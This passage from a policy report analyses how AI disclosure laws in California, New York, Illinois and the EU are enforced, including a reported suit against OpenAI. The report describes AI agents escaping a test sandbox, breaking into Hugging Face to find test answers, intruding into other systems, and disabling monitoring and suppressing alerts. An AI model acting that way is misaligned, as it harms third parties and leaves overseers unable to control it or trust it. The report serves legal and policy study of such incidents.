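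State officials have no automatic right to the unredacted version. If they ask for access, the developer may still redact the report for the usual reasons, so the Attorney General would need a subpoena to see the redacted parts. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, so it should still exist if the Attorney General subpoenas it.

A developer can still be penalised after a favourable audit, because it can "substantially" comply while omitting a required item, and the penalty clause covers any non-compliant document. An unfavourable audit is also useful outside Illinois. Section 10 closely follows California's act, and the attorneys general of California and New York can read a published finding that a developer ignored its framework.

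The audit and framework duties in Illinois both start on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the 30-day period starts when the report is delivered, so the first published findings may not appear until late 2028 or later.

#### Cost, supply and candour

The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers the Illinois act more burdensome than the Trump administration appears to want, and thinks the audit may leave the act more exposed to a federal challenge than the other state laws. Cost is one objection to the audit, but only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to pay for one. A $2 million audit, to use a hypothetical figure, would take 0.4 percent of revenue from the smallest company covered and 0.01 percent from one with $20 billion. Staff time and the risk of leaks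 would add to the burden. The expense is easier to defend if it pays for an auditor to examine internal records than if it pays for checking whether a web page lists the model's languages, which anyone can do for free.

The supply of auditors is a more serious difficulty. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that advises companies on compliance, calls auditor availability "a real constraint" and says the market is still forming. Some audits should still get done, because developers had almost 18 months between the signing of the act and the first audits, few companies are large enough to need one, and auditing firms can hire technical experts on contract. The auditors' independence is less certain, since many of the people who understand frontier evaluations have worked for the developers or tested models for them. The act bans financial interests but doesn't say whether an organisation that earns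 fees from testing a developer's models may also audit the developer's reports on those tests. An express ban would prevent auditors from checking their own work, but it would also reduce the number of eligible auditors.

Cooley also warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation, and advises developers to review how legal privilege applies to the process. Such reports could help a state detect violations, but a developer that fears this may give the auditor only what the act requires and argue over every adverse sentence. Legislators could reduce the penalty for a failure that the developer discloses and corrects during an audit. These concerns did little to slow the bill, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

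### What the European Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 call for, and any further information needed to assess compliance. It does not need to suspect a violation first. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

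If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers how providers must give access and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites Heise. An evaluation can expose a false claim about what a model can do, but it is less useful for deciding whether a provider followed its procedures six months earlier. It also proves little about an old report if the provider has since changed the model.

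Companies that build a model into their own products can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. They may notice that technical documentation is missing or wrong long before an official does.

The Commission sent its first binding requests in late August 2026, within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It concerned summaries of training content, which anyone could see these companies had not published.

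In October Commissioner Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on the official's interpretation.

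On 6 November the Commission asked more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred and which took place in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Even under a binding request, a company can't hand over information it doesn't have, so the effectiveness of a duty to report incidents depends on the developer's own monitoring.

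The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

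### Checking a published document

An outsider can test a framework or transparency report under SB 53 in roughly this order. The first six steps are for checking whether the document complies, and the last two are for finding broken promises and false statements.

1. **Was it due?** Check the developer's revenue for the previous calendar year, any evidence of training compute and, for a modified model, the framework's own test of a substantial modification.
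2. **Was it on time?** Compare the model's release date with archived copies of the page.
3. **Can an ordinary reader find it?** Start from the company's home page.
4. **For a transparency report, are the basic items there?** Look for the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Then look for the large developer's four summaries: its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework.
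5. **For a framework, does it describe an approach to all ten subjects?** Mark any passage that names a subject without describing what the developer does about it.
6. **Does the developer explain each redaction?** The explanation should cover both the kind of material and the reason for removing it.
7. **Does the report match the framework?** List what the framework requires at the capability level the developer has declared, and look for each item in the report.
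8. **Do the company's other statements match?** Compare launch posts, interviews and testimony with the results in the report.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex can serve as a test of the steps that need judgement. For the fourth step, the card includes a risk assessment and its result, a High rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI's reliance on proxy tests for long-range autonomy is a weakness in the testing, but it does not make the card incomplete. The act requires a summary of the assessments a developer made and sets no standard for their quality.

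At the seventh step, a checker would find the mismatch behind the Midas Project's allegation, between the safeguards listed in the Preparedness Framework and the monitoring described in the card. The checker would record a possible breach of the framework, and would need internal usage records and evidence of the model's autonomy to confirm it.

The eighth step adds little here because OpenAI disclosed the limits of its monitoring in the card. A checker could reach this point with two public documents. Going further would require the Attorney General to subpoena OpenAI's records, or someone who worked on the launch to come forward.

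## Bringing a case

A watchdog or employee who finds that a report is missing or a statement is false needs a public authority to act on it. In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the main penalty, and a court decides whether to impose it. In the European Union, the Commission investigates the provider, hears its defence and sets the fine itself.

### How a state case runs

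An attorney general usually begins by requesting records by letter or subpoena. If the developer withholds them, the office can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. It can also file a lawsuit and obtain the records through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The developer can try to end the lawsuit early by arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, would not amount to a violation. If that fails, the case proceeds to discovery, expert reports and a trial, unless the parties settle. The court sets any penalty, and either side can appeal.

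A case over a missing transparency report could finish within months, because a judge might decide it on the documents without a trial. A case over a disputed framework breach would take much longer. For example, California sued Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh in 2016 and won in January 2020, and the appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2022. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

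The state may have only one year to sue. SB 53 sets no deadline, and California's general deadline for suing over penalties owed to the state is one year. The Unfair Competition Law allows four. If the one-year limit applies and runs from the breach, the Attorney General would have to sue over the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex by February 2027. A court might instead count from when the state learned of the breach. Legislators could avoid that argument by writing a longer period into the act.

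### How a Commission case runs

After gathering information and, if necessary, evaluating the model, the European Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can respond before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. A provider that disagrees with the decision has to go to court to challenge it.

Even without a trial, the process can take years. The Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company two years later, and X's challenge is still before the EU's General Court. An AI case could move faster if the provider failed to answer a request, since the Commission would mainly need to prove what it asked for, what it received and that the provider was at least negligent.

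| Step | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Attorney general | Commission, through its AI Office |
| Ways to get evidence | Subpoena, then discovery | Binding requests and model evaluations |
| Developer's formal defence | In court, after the complaint | To the Commission, after preliminary findings |
| Decision on the sum | Court | Commission |
| Review | State appeal courts | Court of Justice of the European Union |

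### Discretion, expertise and politics

Neither an attorney general nor the Commission has to act on a violation. An attorney general can ignore it, send a warning letter or sue, and a watchdog that disagrees cannot bring the penalty case itself. The Commission has similar freedom. Both can therefore overlook a missing web address and concentrate on serious failures, but a developer's risk of a penalty depends on the priorities of whoever is in office.

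The Commission has more technical help than a state attorney general. Its AI Office employs specialists and can appoint independent experts, and a scientific panel can alert it to systemic risks. A state attorney general's lawyers can prove on their own that a web page is missing, but they need outside experts to show that a company's monitoring fell short of its promises. New York's new office, DIGIT, could supply some of that expertise to the state's Attorney General. The judge in a state case will probably have no technical background, but is more independent of the prosecution than Commission officials who investigate a company and then fine it.

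All three states elect their attorneys general, who therefore have reason both to pursue unpopular companies and to worry about the local economy. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That investment helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Voters do not directly elect the Commission, but foreign governments can put pressure on it, as the US Justice Department did when it intervened on behalf of X.

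### Orders, corrections and private suits

SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties and does not authorise a court to order a developer to publish a missing document or follow its framework. An attorney general who wants such an order can plead the failure as an "unlawful" practice under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts issue orders of this kind, called injunctions. A company that intentionally violates an injunction faces a further penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of continuing conduct counts as a separate violation. A full year of disobedience could therefore cost up to about $2.2 million. The judge could also hold the company in contempt.

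In Europe, the Commission can request such changes itself and fine a provider that refuses.

SB 53 gives developers no right to correct a failure before being sued, but the Attorney General can offer the chance informally, by writing to the developer and dropping the matter once it publishes. European law has a more formal arrangement for systemic risks. If a provider offers to take specific measures during a structured dialogue with the AI Office, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The public then gets the safeguard sooner, but without finding out whether the provider had broken the law.

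Barring private suits protects developers from large numbers of claims over trivial omissions. It also leaves the public dependent on one office to enforce the law, and that office may be too busy or unwilling to act. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the SB 53 penalty, but unlike the other two states, California does not expressly exclude private suits.

California's Unfair Competition Law may leave a gap in that protection. Private persons can sue under it if they lost money or property because of an unlawful practice, and courts often let them rely on statutes they could not enforce directly. A customer who paid for a model because of a false safety claim might qualify, but could seek only an injunction and the return of money, not a penalty. SB 53 does not clearly settle whether a private plaintiff can rely on it in this way.

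Private groups can also sue over AI risk without seeking a penalty. On 12 November 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

### California v. OpenAI

Four days later, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, plus up to 100 defendants whom the state may identify later. The state has yet to prove its allegations.

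#### The July attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To get an accurate reading, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

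According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

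Bonta argues that OpenAI should have foreseen this. He alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that in the preceding weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' systems. He also cites later discoveries of similar conduct, including intrusions into foreign government databases and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which agents gained administrator-level access. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) gives the example of an agent's intrusion in June into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

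#### The subpoena dispute

Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company looked forward to working with Bonta's office and would provide information about the incident, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena.

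By then the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had handed over. Bonta alleges that it provided only "a smattering of publicly available information", company blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders describing selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It told Myrow that it had briefed the office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

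They also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed about other incidents. According to the complaint, as Xinhua describes it, the company told investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent could escape a test without damaging anything, but without the details it says OpenAI withheld, the state cannot tell how many of the undisclosed cases were harmless.

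Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena and waited for the records before suing. By suing first, he can use discovery to get them, but OpenAI can also demand evidence from the state. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. But the public may see little of it if the parties settle before trial.

#### The two claims

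The state's claim under the Unfair Competition Law covers both OpenAI's conduct and its public statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that its safeguards and monitoring were inadequate. He also alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies.

The claim about misleading statements seems easier to prove. A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and learned of a two-day attack from the victim, a judge could reasonably find the promise misleading. OpenAI can reply that it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years and never guaranteed that its controls would work. The outcome will depend on the exact statements, who relied on them and what OpenAI's staff knew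 at the time.

The claim that the testing itself was unfair is harder to prove. OpenAI has a good argument that it must remove safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is, and that a court order discouraging such tests could leave dangerous abilities undiscovered. The state can answer that it objects to weak containment and monitoring, not to testing. But the state still has to show what containment would have been adequate in July, when the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

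The state's other claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against conduct that interferes with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. This is the more ambitious claim, because the July attack directly hit one company and a risk to the general public is harder to prove than an injury to a particular victim. The later incidents help the state because they suggest a continuing danger to many organisations.

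#### What the state wants

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. Such orders could change how the company tests models, which a one-time penalty would not do. But a judge would have to make the orders specific enough to enforce, and they could soon go out of date as models improve.

The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 loss-of-control incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the maximum would be $400,000, less than half of one SB 53 penalty. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations by the number of people the misleading statements reached.

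The state also asks the court to make OpenAI return money or property that it obtained through the alleged violations and surrender any profits from them, a remedy called disgorgement. The amount is hard to estimate. OpenAI did not sell the experimental models it was testing, so the state may have to link OpenAI's profits to customers who trusted its statements about safety.

#### OpenAI's reply

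OpenAI argues that the lawsuit appears to "single out" the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said the company would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office.

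The first point is not a complete defence, because a company can break the law even if its competitors do the same. It may even help Bonta argue that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI's improvements are more relevant, since a judge may see less need for an injunction if the company has already fixed the problem. Bonta will presumably point to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

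Myrow reports that fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the July Hugging Face attack, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has opened an industry-wide investigation. A demand to preserve records stops the company from claiming later that it deleted them in the ordinary course of business, but it is neither a lawsuit nor an accusation that OpenAI broke the law. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused its users, in cases that do not concern the attack.

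### Did SB 53 cover the attack?

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. The state may still be relying on SB 53, because it can treat a breach of the act as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law without listing the act in the caption.

OpenAI probably did not have to report the July attack under SB 53. Nobody has alleged that the attack injured anyone, and it fell far short of the act's definition of a catastrophe. The only other rule that could have required a report is the one on models that deceive their developer.

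The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the rule on deception and may not cover a test of hacking ability, so KQED slightly overstates it in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception to get around OpenAI's controls, and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. Exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deception.

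The agents' suppression of monitoring alerts is a better candidate for a reportable incident. OpenAI was using the agents internally, not necessarily testing them for deception, and hiding an alert from a supervisor is close to what the legislature described. The state would still need evidence of how the agents suppressed the alerts and how much danger this created.

SB 53's other duties might apply even if the reporting duty did not. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored include the framework SB 53 requires, the state could seek a penalty for violating it, though by July that framework committed OpenAI only to "appropriate" mitigations. A public assurance about test security could also be a false statement under the act, but only if it concerned catastrophic risk or OpenAI's management of that risk. OpenAI could argue that a general claim about sandboxes concerned neither.

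Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that more work remains. Legislators could cover a future attack like this one by requiring developers to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would then file more reports, some about trivial events, so the rule might need a threshold based on the data accessed or the length of the intrusion.

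### What general law adds

Under general law, the state can challenge unsafe conduct even when the developer has published every required document. General law also covers companies below SB 53's revenue threshold. The table compares the laws as they might apply to a large frontier developer.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | One of four listed failures | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Unreasonable interference with a right the public shares |
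| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation | None |
| Injunction | Not in the penalty clause | Yes | Yes, to end the nuisance |
| Good-faith exception for false statements | Yes | No | Not applicable |

SB 53 is more useful than general law when a document is missing, because the state has to prove only that the developer owed the document and failed to publish it. Claiming that the failure was "unfair" under general law tends to lead to a long argument about costs and benefits. The act can also help the state in a general-law case, because an attorney general can compare what the company's published framework said about its safeguards with what the company did.

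Relying on general law makes it harder for developers to know how to comply. SB 53 lists what they must publish, but no statute specifies how secure a sandbox must be to avoid a public nuisance. If Bonta wins, other companies will have to work out what to change from the judgment or from a settlement.

### Penalties so far

New York and Illinois cannot penalise anyone under their acts until 2027. By early December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, which it must open before it can fine either company.

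Penalties under California's SB 53 have been available since January 2026. In February, Nolan wrote that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex might become the law's first test. The penalties the state requests in its November suit come from the Unfair Competition Law. Lawsuits are an incomplete measure of enforcement. If the attorney general's office writes to a developer about a missing report and the developer then publishes it, outsiders may never hear of the letter.

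### Challenges to the laws themselves

A developer accused of violating a disclosure law can argue that the law is invalid. xAI made this argument against a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the statute violated the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Sokhansanj notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that developers could raise the same arguments against other AI transparency laws.

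In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block AB 2013, California's AI training-transparency law, while xAI's challenge proceeds, finding that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

The trade-secret argument should be weaker against SB 53, because developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but the free-speech argument may be stronger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because those reports would reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to reveal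 its opinions about catastrophic risk. The state could reply that a framework describes the company's own procedures and that test results are facts.

#### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

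An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example by placing too great a burden on trade between states. The Supreme Court made the argument about trade harder in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork produced elsewhere. The communications agency would also have to show that Congress gave it power over AI developers, which is doubtful.

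The state laws remain enforceable until a court or Congress blocks them. A developer that stops publishing because it expects them to be blocked could owe penalties for the whole time it wasn't publishing if it is wrong. The uncertainty still helps developers in negotiations, because an attorney general who might lose a long constitutional case has a reason to accept a small settlement and a promise to publish.

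Preemption would probably affect SB 53 more than the suit against OpenAI. The 2025 moratorium made an exception for generally applicable laws, and a law against deceiving customers applies to car dealers as much as to AI companies. A future federal statute could preempt more, depending on the wording of any such exception. Congress would also need to specify whether states could still collect penalties for violations before the statute took effect.

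#### Federal equivalence

California and Illinois may let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports, even if that standard is not a binding rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer opts in by telling the office.

Because guidance documents qualify, a company that opts into voluntary federal guidance could face a state penalty for ignoring it, but a developer may prefer filing one federal report to filing several state ones. The arrangement covers only incident reports, so the developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under state law.

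## Testing whether penalties make developers publish

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, so nobody can yet compare how developers behaved before and after one. Economists have a standard way to predict whether a penalty will change behaviour, and governments have already tried to make drug companies, universities and employers publish information they would rather keep private.

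### The basic calculation

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice people make when the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A one-in-two chance of paying $1 million and a one-in-fifty chance of paying $25 million both carry an expected penalty of $500,000. On this reasoning, a state can raise the penalty and spend less on investigators without weakening deterrence.

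A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed the idea in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000). Under their basic rule, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance that the offender pays. If a violation does $1 million of harm and one offender in ten pays, the penalty should be $10 million. They also gave reasons for a state to be wary of very large penalties that are rarely imposed. Offenders can't pay more than they own, many people dislike large risks, and a company that already faces the maximum penalty for a small violation has little reason to avoid a bigger one.

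Applied to a safety document, the theory predicts that a developer will publish if

c + L < pF + R

where:

- c is the cost of preparing the document;
- L is the liability and competitive loss that publishing creates;
- p is the chance of a sanction for not publishing;
- F is the penalty; and
- R is whatever else the developer loses by staying silent, such as customers, staff or the goodwill of regulators.

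Suppose a transparency report costs $0.5 million to prepare and contains a bad test result that would cost the developer $5 million in lawsuits and lost sales. Publishing then costs $5.5 million. The table shows how large the other losses from not publishing must be before the developer publishes. All the numbers are invented.

| Penalty (F) | Chance of a sanction (p) | Expected penalty (pF) | Other losses needed (R) |
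|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1% | $10,000 | More than $5.49 million |
| $1 million | 50% | $0.5 million | More than $5 million |
| $1 million | 100% | $1 million | More than $4.5 million |
| $600 million | 0.1% | $0.6 million | More than $4.9 million |
| $600 million | 1% | $6 million | None |

A $1 million penalty is not enough by itself to make a developer publish, even if punishment is certain. Even if California doubled its enforcement staff, it would still depend on developers' fear of losing customers or employees. A $600 million penalty, the European ceiling for a developer with $20 billion in turnover, is enough by itself if the chance of paying it is above about 0.9 percent. But F is the penalty the developer expects, and the Commission will seldom impose a fine near the ceiling. If the developer expects a $6 million fine, the chance of paying it would have to be above 92 percent.

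If a report contains nothing embarrassing, L is close to zero, and a developer that doesn't publish saves only the $0.5 million cost of preparing it. A 50 percent chance of a $1 million penalty has an expected cost equal to that saving, so any loss of goodwill makes publishing the better choice. The American penalties may therefore be large enough for routine documents but too small for the ones outsiders would most want to read.

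A developer is sanctioned only if somebody notices the failure, an official pursues it and a court agrees. If those chances are 90, 20 and 80 percent, the chance of a sanction, p, is 14.4 percent, and the expected value of a $1 million penalty is $144,000. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the act for providing no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism is stronger for false reports than for missing ones, for which p depends mostly on whether the Attorney General decides to act.

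### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers two choices, but a developer can also publish a vague report. In the next example, also invented, a developer that publishes nothing has a 50 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, while one that publishes a vague report has a 5 percent chance of the same penalty.

| Choice | Preparation | Liability and competitive loss | Expected penalty | Other losses | Total |
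|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | $0.5 million | $5 million | None | None | $5.5 million |
| Vague report | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.05 million | $1 million | $2.05 million |
| No report | None | None | $0.5 million | $6 million | $6.5 million |

The developer publishes the vague report. For the full report to be cheaper, the expected penalty for vagueness would have to exceed $3.5 million, which at a 5 percent chance of being penalised means a penalty of more than $70 million. Legislators who don't want to set a penalty that large could specify the required contents more exactly. A vague report would then be easier to penalise, and the developer would lose more goodwill by publishing one because readers could see what was missing.

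The people who make a company's decisions may also have different incentives from the company itself. A manager who leaves out a bad result may earn a bonus for launching on time, while the company pays the penalty three years later, perhaps after the manager has left. In that case the penalty works only if the company disciplines its own staff. Other failures are accidental, as when a lawyer forgets a quarterly deadline, and a fairly small penalty would give the company enough reason to set up reminders.

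Nobody inside the company knows p, so managers guess it from the cases they have heard about. The first public penalty could therefore change behaviour more than its amount would suggest. An attorney general who resolves a case with a private letter gets one document published but does not change other companies' guesses.

Not publishing may also just delay the loss. If a court later orders the developer to publish, the developer pays the penalty and still suffers the liability and competitive loss. But a delay can be valuable in this industry, because a company may have replaced the model by the time the bad result comes out.

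Plenty of companies publish simply because the law requires it, without comparing costs. The formula can include that attitude in R, the losses from silence, if companies see breaking the law as a loss in itself. But it assumes that R stays the same when the state adds a penalty, and a well-known experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

### A fine that made things worse

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran the experiment in ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, and reported it in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six centres began to charge 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. Late collections at the six centres rose over the following weeks to roughly double their earlier level. The six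 centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but lateness stayed high.

One explanation is that parents felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until they could pay for the time. In the formula, this would mean that the fine added a few shekels to pF but reduced R by more. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered that parents might not have known how the centres would respond to lateness, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen.

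Both explanations could apply to an AI developer. Before SB 53, a company that published nothing risked an unknown reaction from legislators, customers and its own researchers. Now that the law caps the penalty at $1 million, a cynical executive might conclude that the state has set a low price for not publishing. The company's safety staff would then find it harder to argue that publishing is what a responsible developer does.

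There are good reasons not to apply the result directly to developers. The parents paid a small charge to people they saw every day, and paying it implied no accusation. A developer pays a civil penalty after the state has publicly accused it of breaking the law, and after a judgment it can lose contracts and face closer scrutiny elsewhere. Companies also have compliance departments, whose job is to prevent violations regardless of how anyone feels about them. The experiment covered only ten centres and one very small fine, so it cannot show how large a fine would have to be to reduce lateness.

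The $1,000-a-day penalty for a missing ownership statement in New York and Illinois is the sanction in the frontier AI laws that most resembles the Haifa fine. The sum is small, but paying it doesn't free a developer from the duty, because a developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement. Legislators who worry that other penalties will look like a price can likewise make clear that payment does not end the duty.

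### Clinical trials

American law on clinical trials gives the best evidence on a large daily penalty that nobody enforces. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to post the results of many trials on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of each trial's main completion date. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers. The FDA, which regulates medicines, can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial, or over $3.6 million for a year's delay.

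DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9 percent). Including late submissions, they had submitted results for 63.8 percent, leaving 1,523 trials with none. The share reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018, six months after the first deadlines under the new rule.

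DeVito and colleagues found no enforcement action and concluded that lack of enforcement probably explained the poor compliance. Their study did not test that explanation directly, because it had no comparison group of sponsors that faced real fines. But it does show that non-compliance can be widespread even when the maximum penalty is high. Anyone can work out which results are late from the completion dates in the registry, so detection was not the problem. If officials never act, the expected penalty is zero even when every violation is certain to be noticed.

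Even without fines, the deadline had some effect. Sponsors submitted many more results as their due dates approached, and the typical trial was 59 days late. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-industry sponsors. Sponsors with the most trials on the registry had nearly 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. Government sponsors did worst, reporting 31.4 percent of their trials on time.

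These differences are encouraging for the AI laws, because the developers that face penalties are large companies with legal staff. However, once a trial was overdue, its results were more likely to stay unpublished if the sponsor was a company. Companies may have been less likely to forget a deadline but more likely to miss one on purpose, though the registry doesn't record motives.

Compliance was much higher in another group of trials under the same act. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials that supported FDA approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs before and after the law applied. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of 101 earlier trials and for all 41 later ones, including 32 within 30 days of the drug's approval. The sample is small and leaves out drugs the FDA did not approve. Still, a company seeking approval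 needs the FDA's goodwill for a product that may be worth billions, so R was probably far larger for these sponsors than for a university with an old trial and no product to sell.

A legal duty may also raise reporting even when officials do not collect fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46 percent of trials at seven universities had summary results on the registry, compared with 77 percent in another study of trials covered by a US legal or funding mandate. The authors think mandates help even without enforced penalties. That is plausible, but the two groups of trials differ in other ways that may explain some of the gap.

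The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance to the drug company Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than three years after the first results fell due under the new rule. The notice gave the company 30 days to submit its results before it could face a fine. A state attorney general could follow the same steps but send the first notice within a month of the first missed deadline.

### Bias audits in New York City

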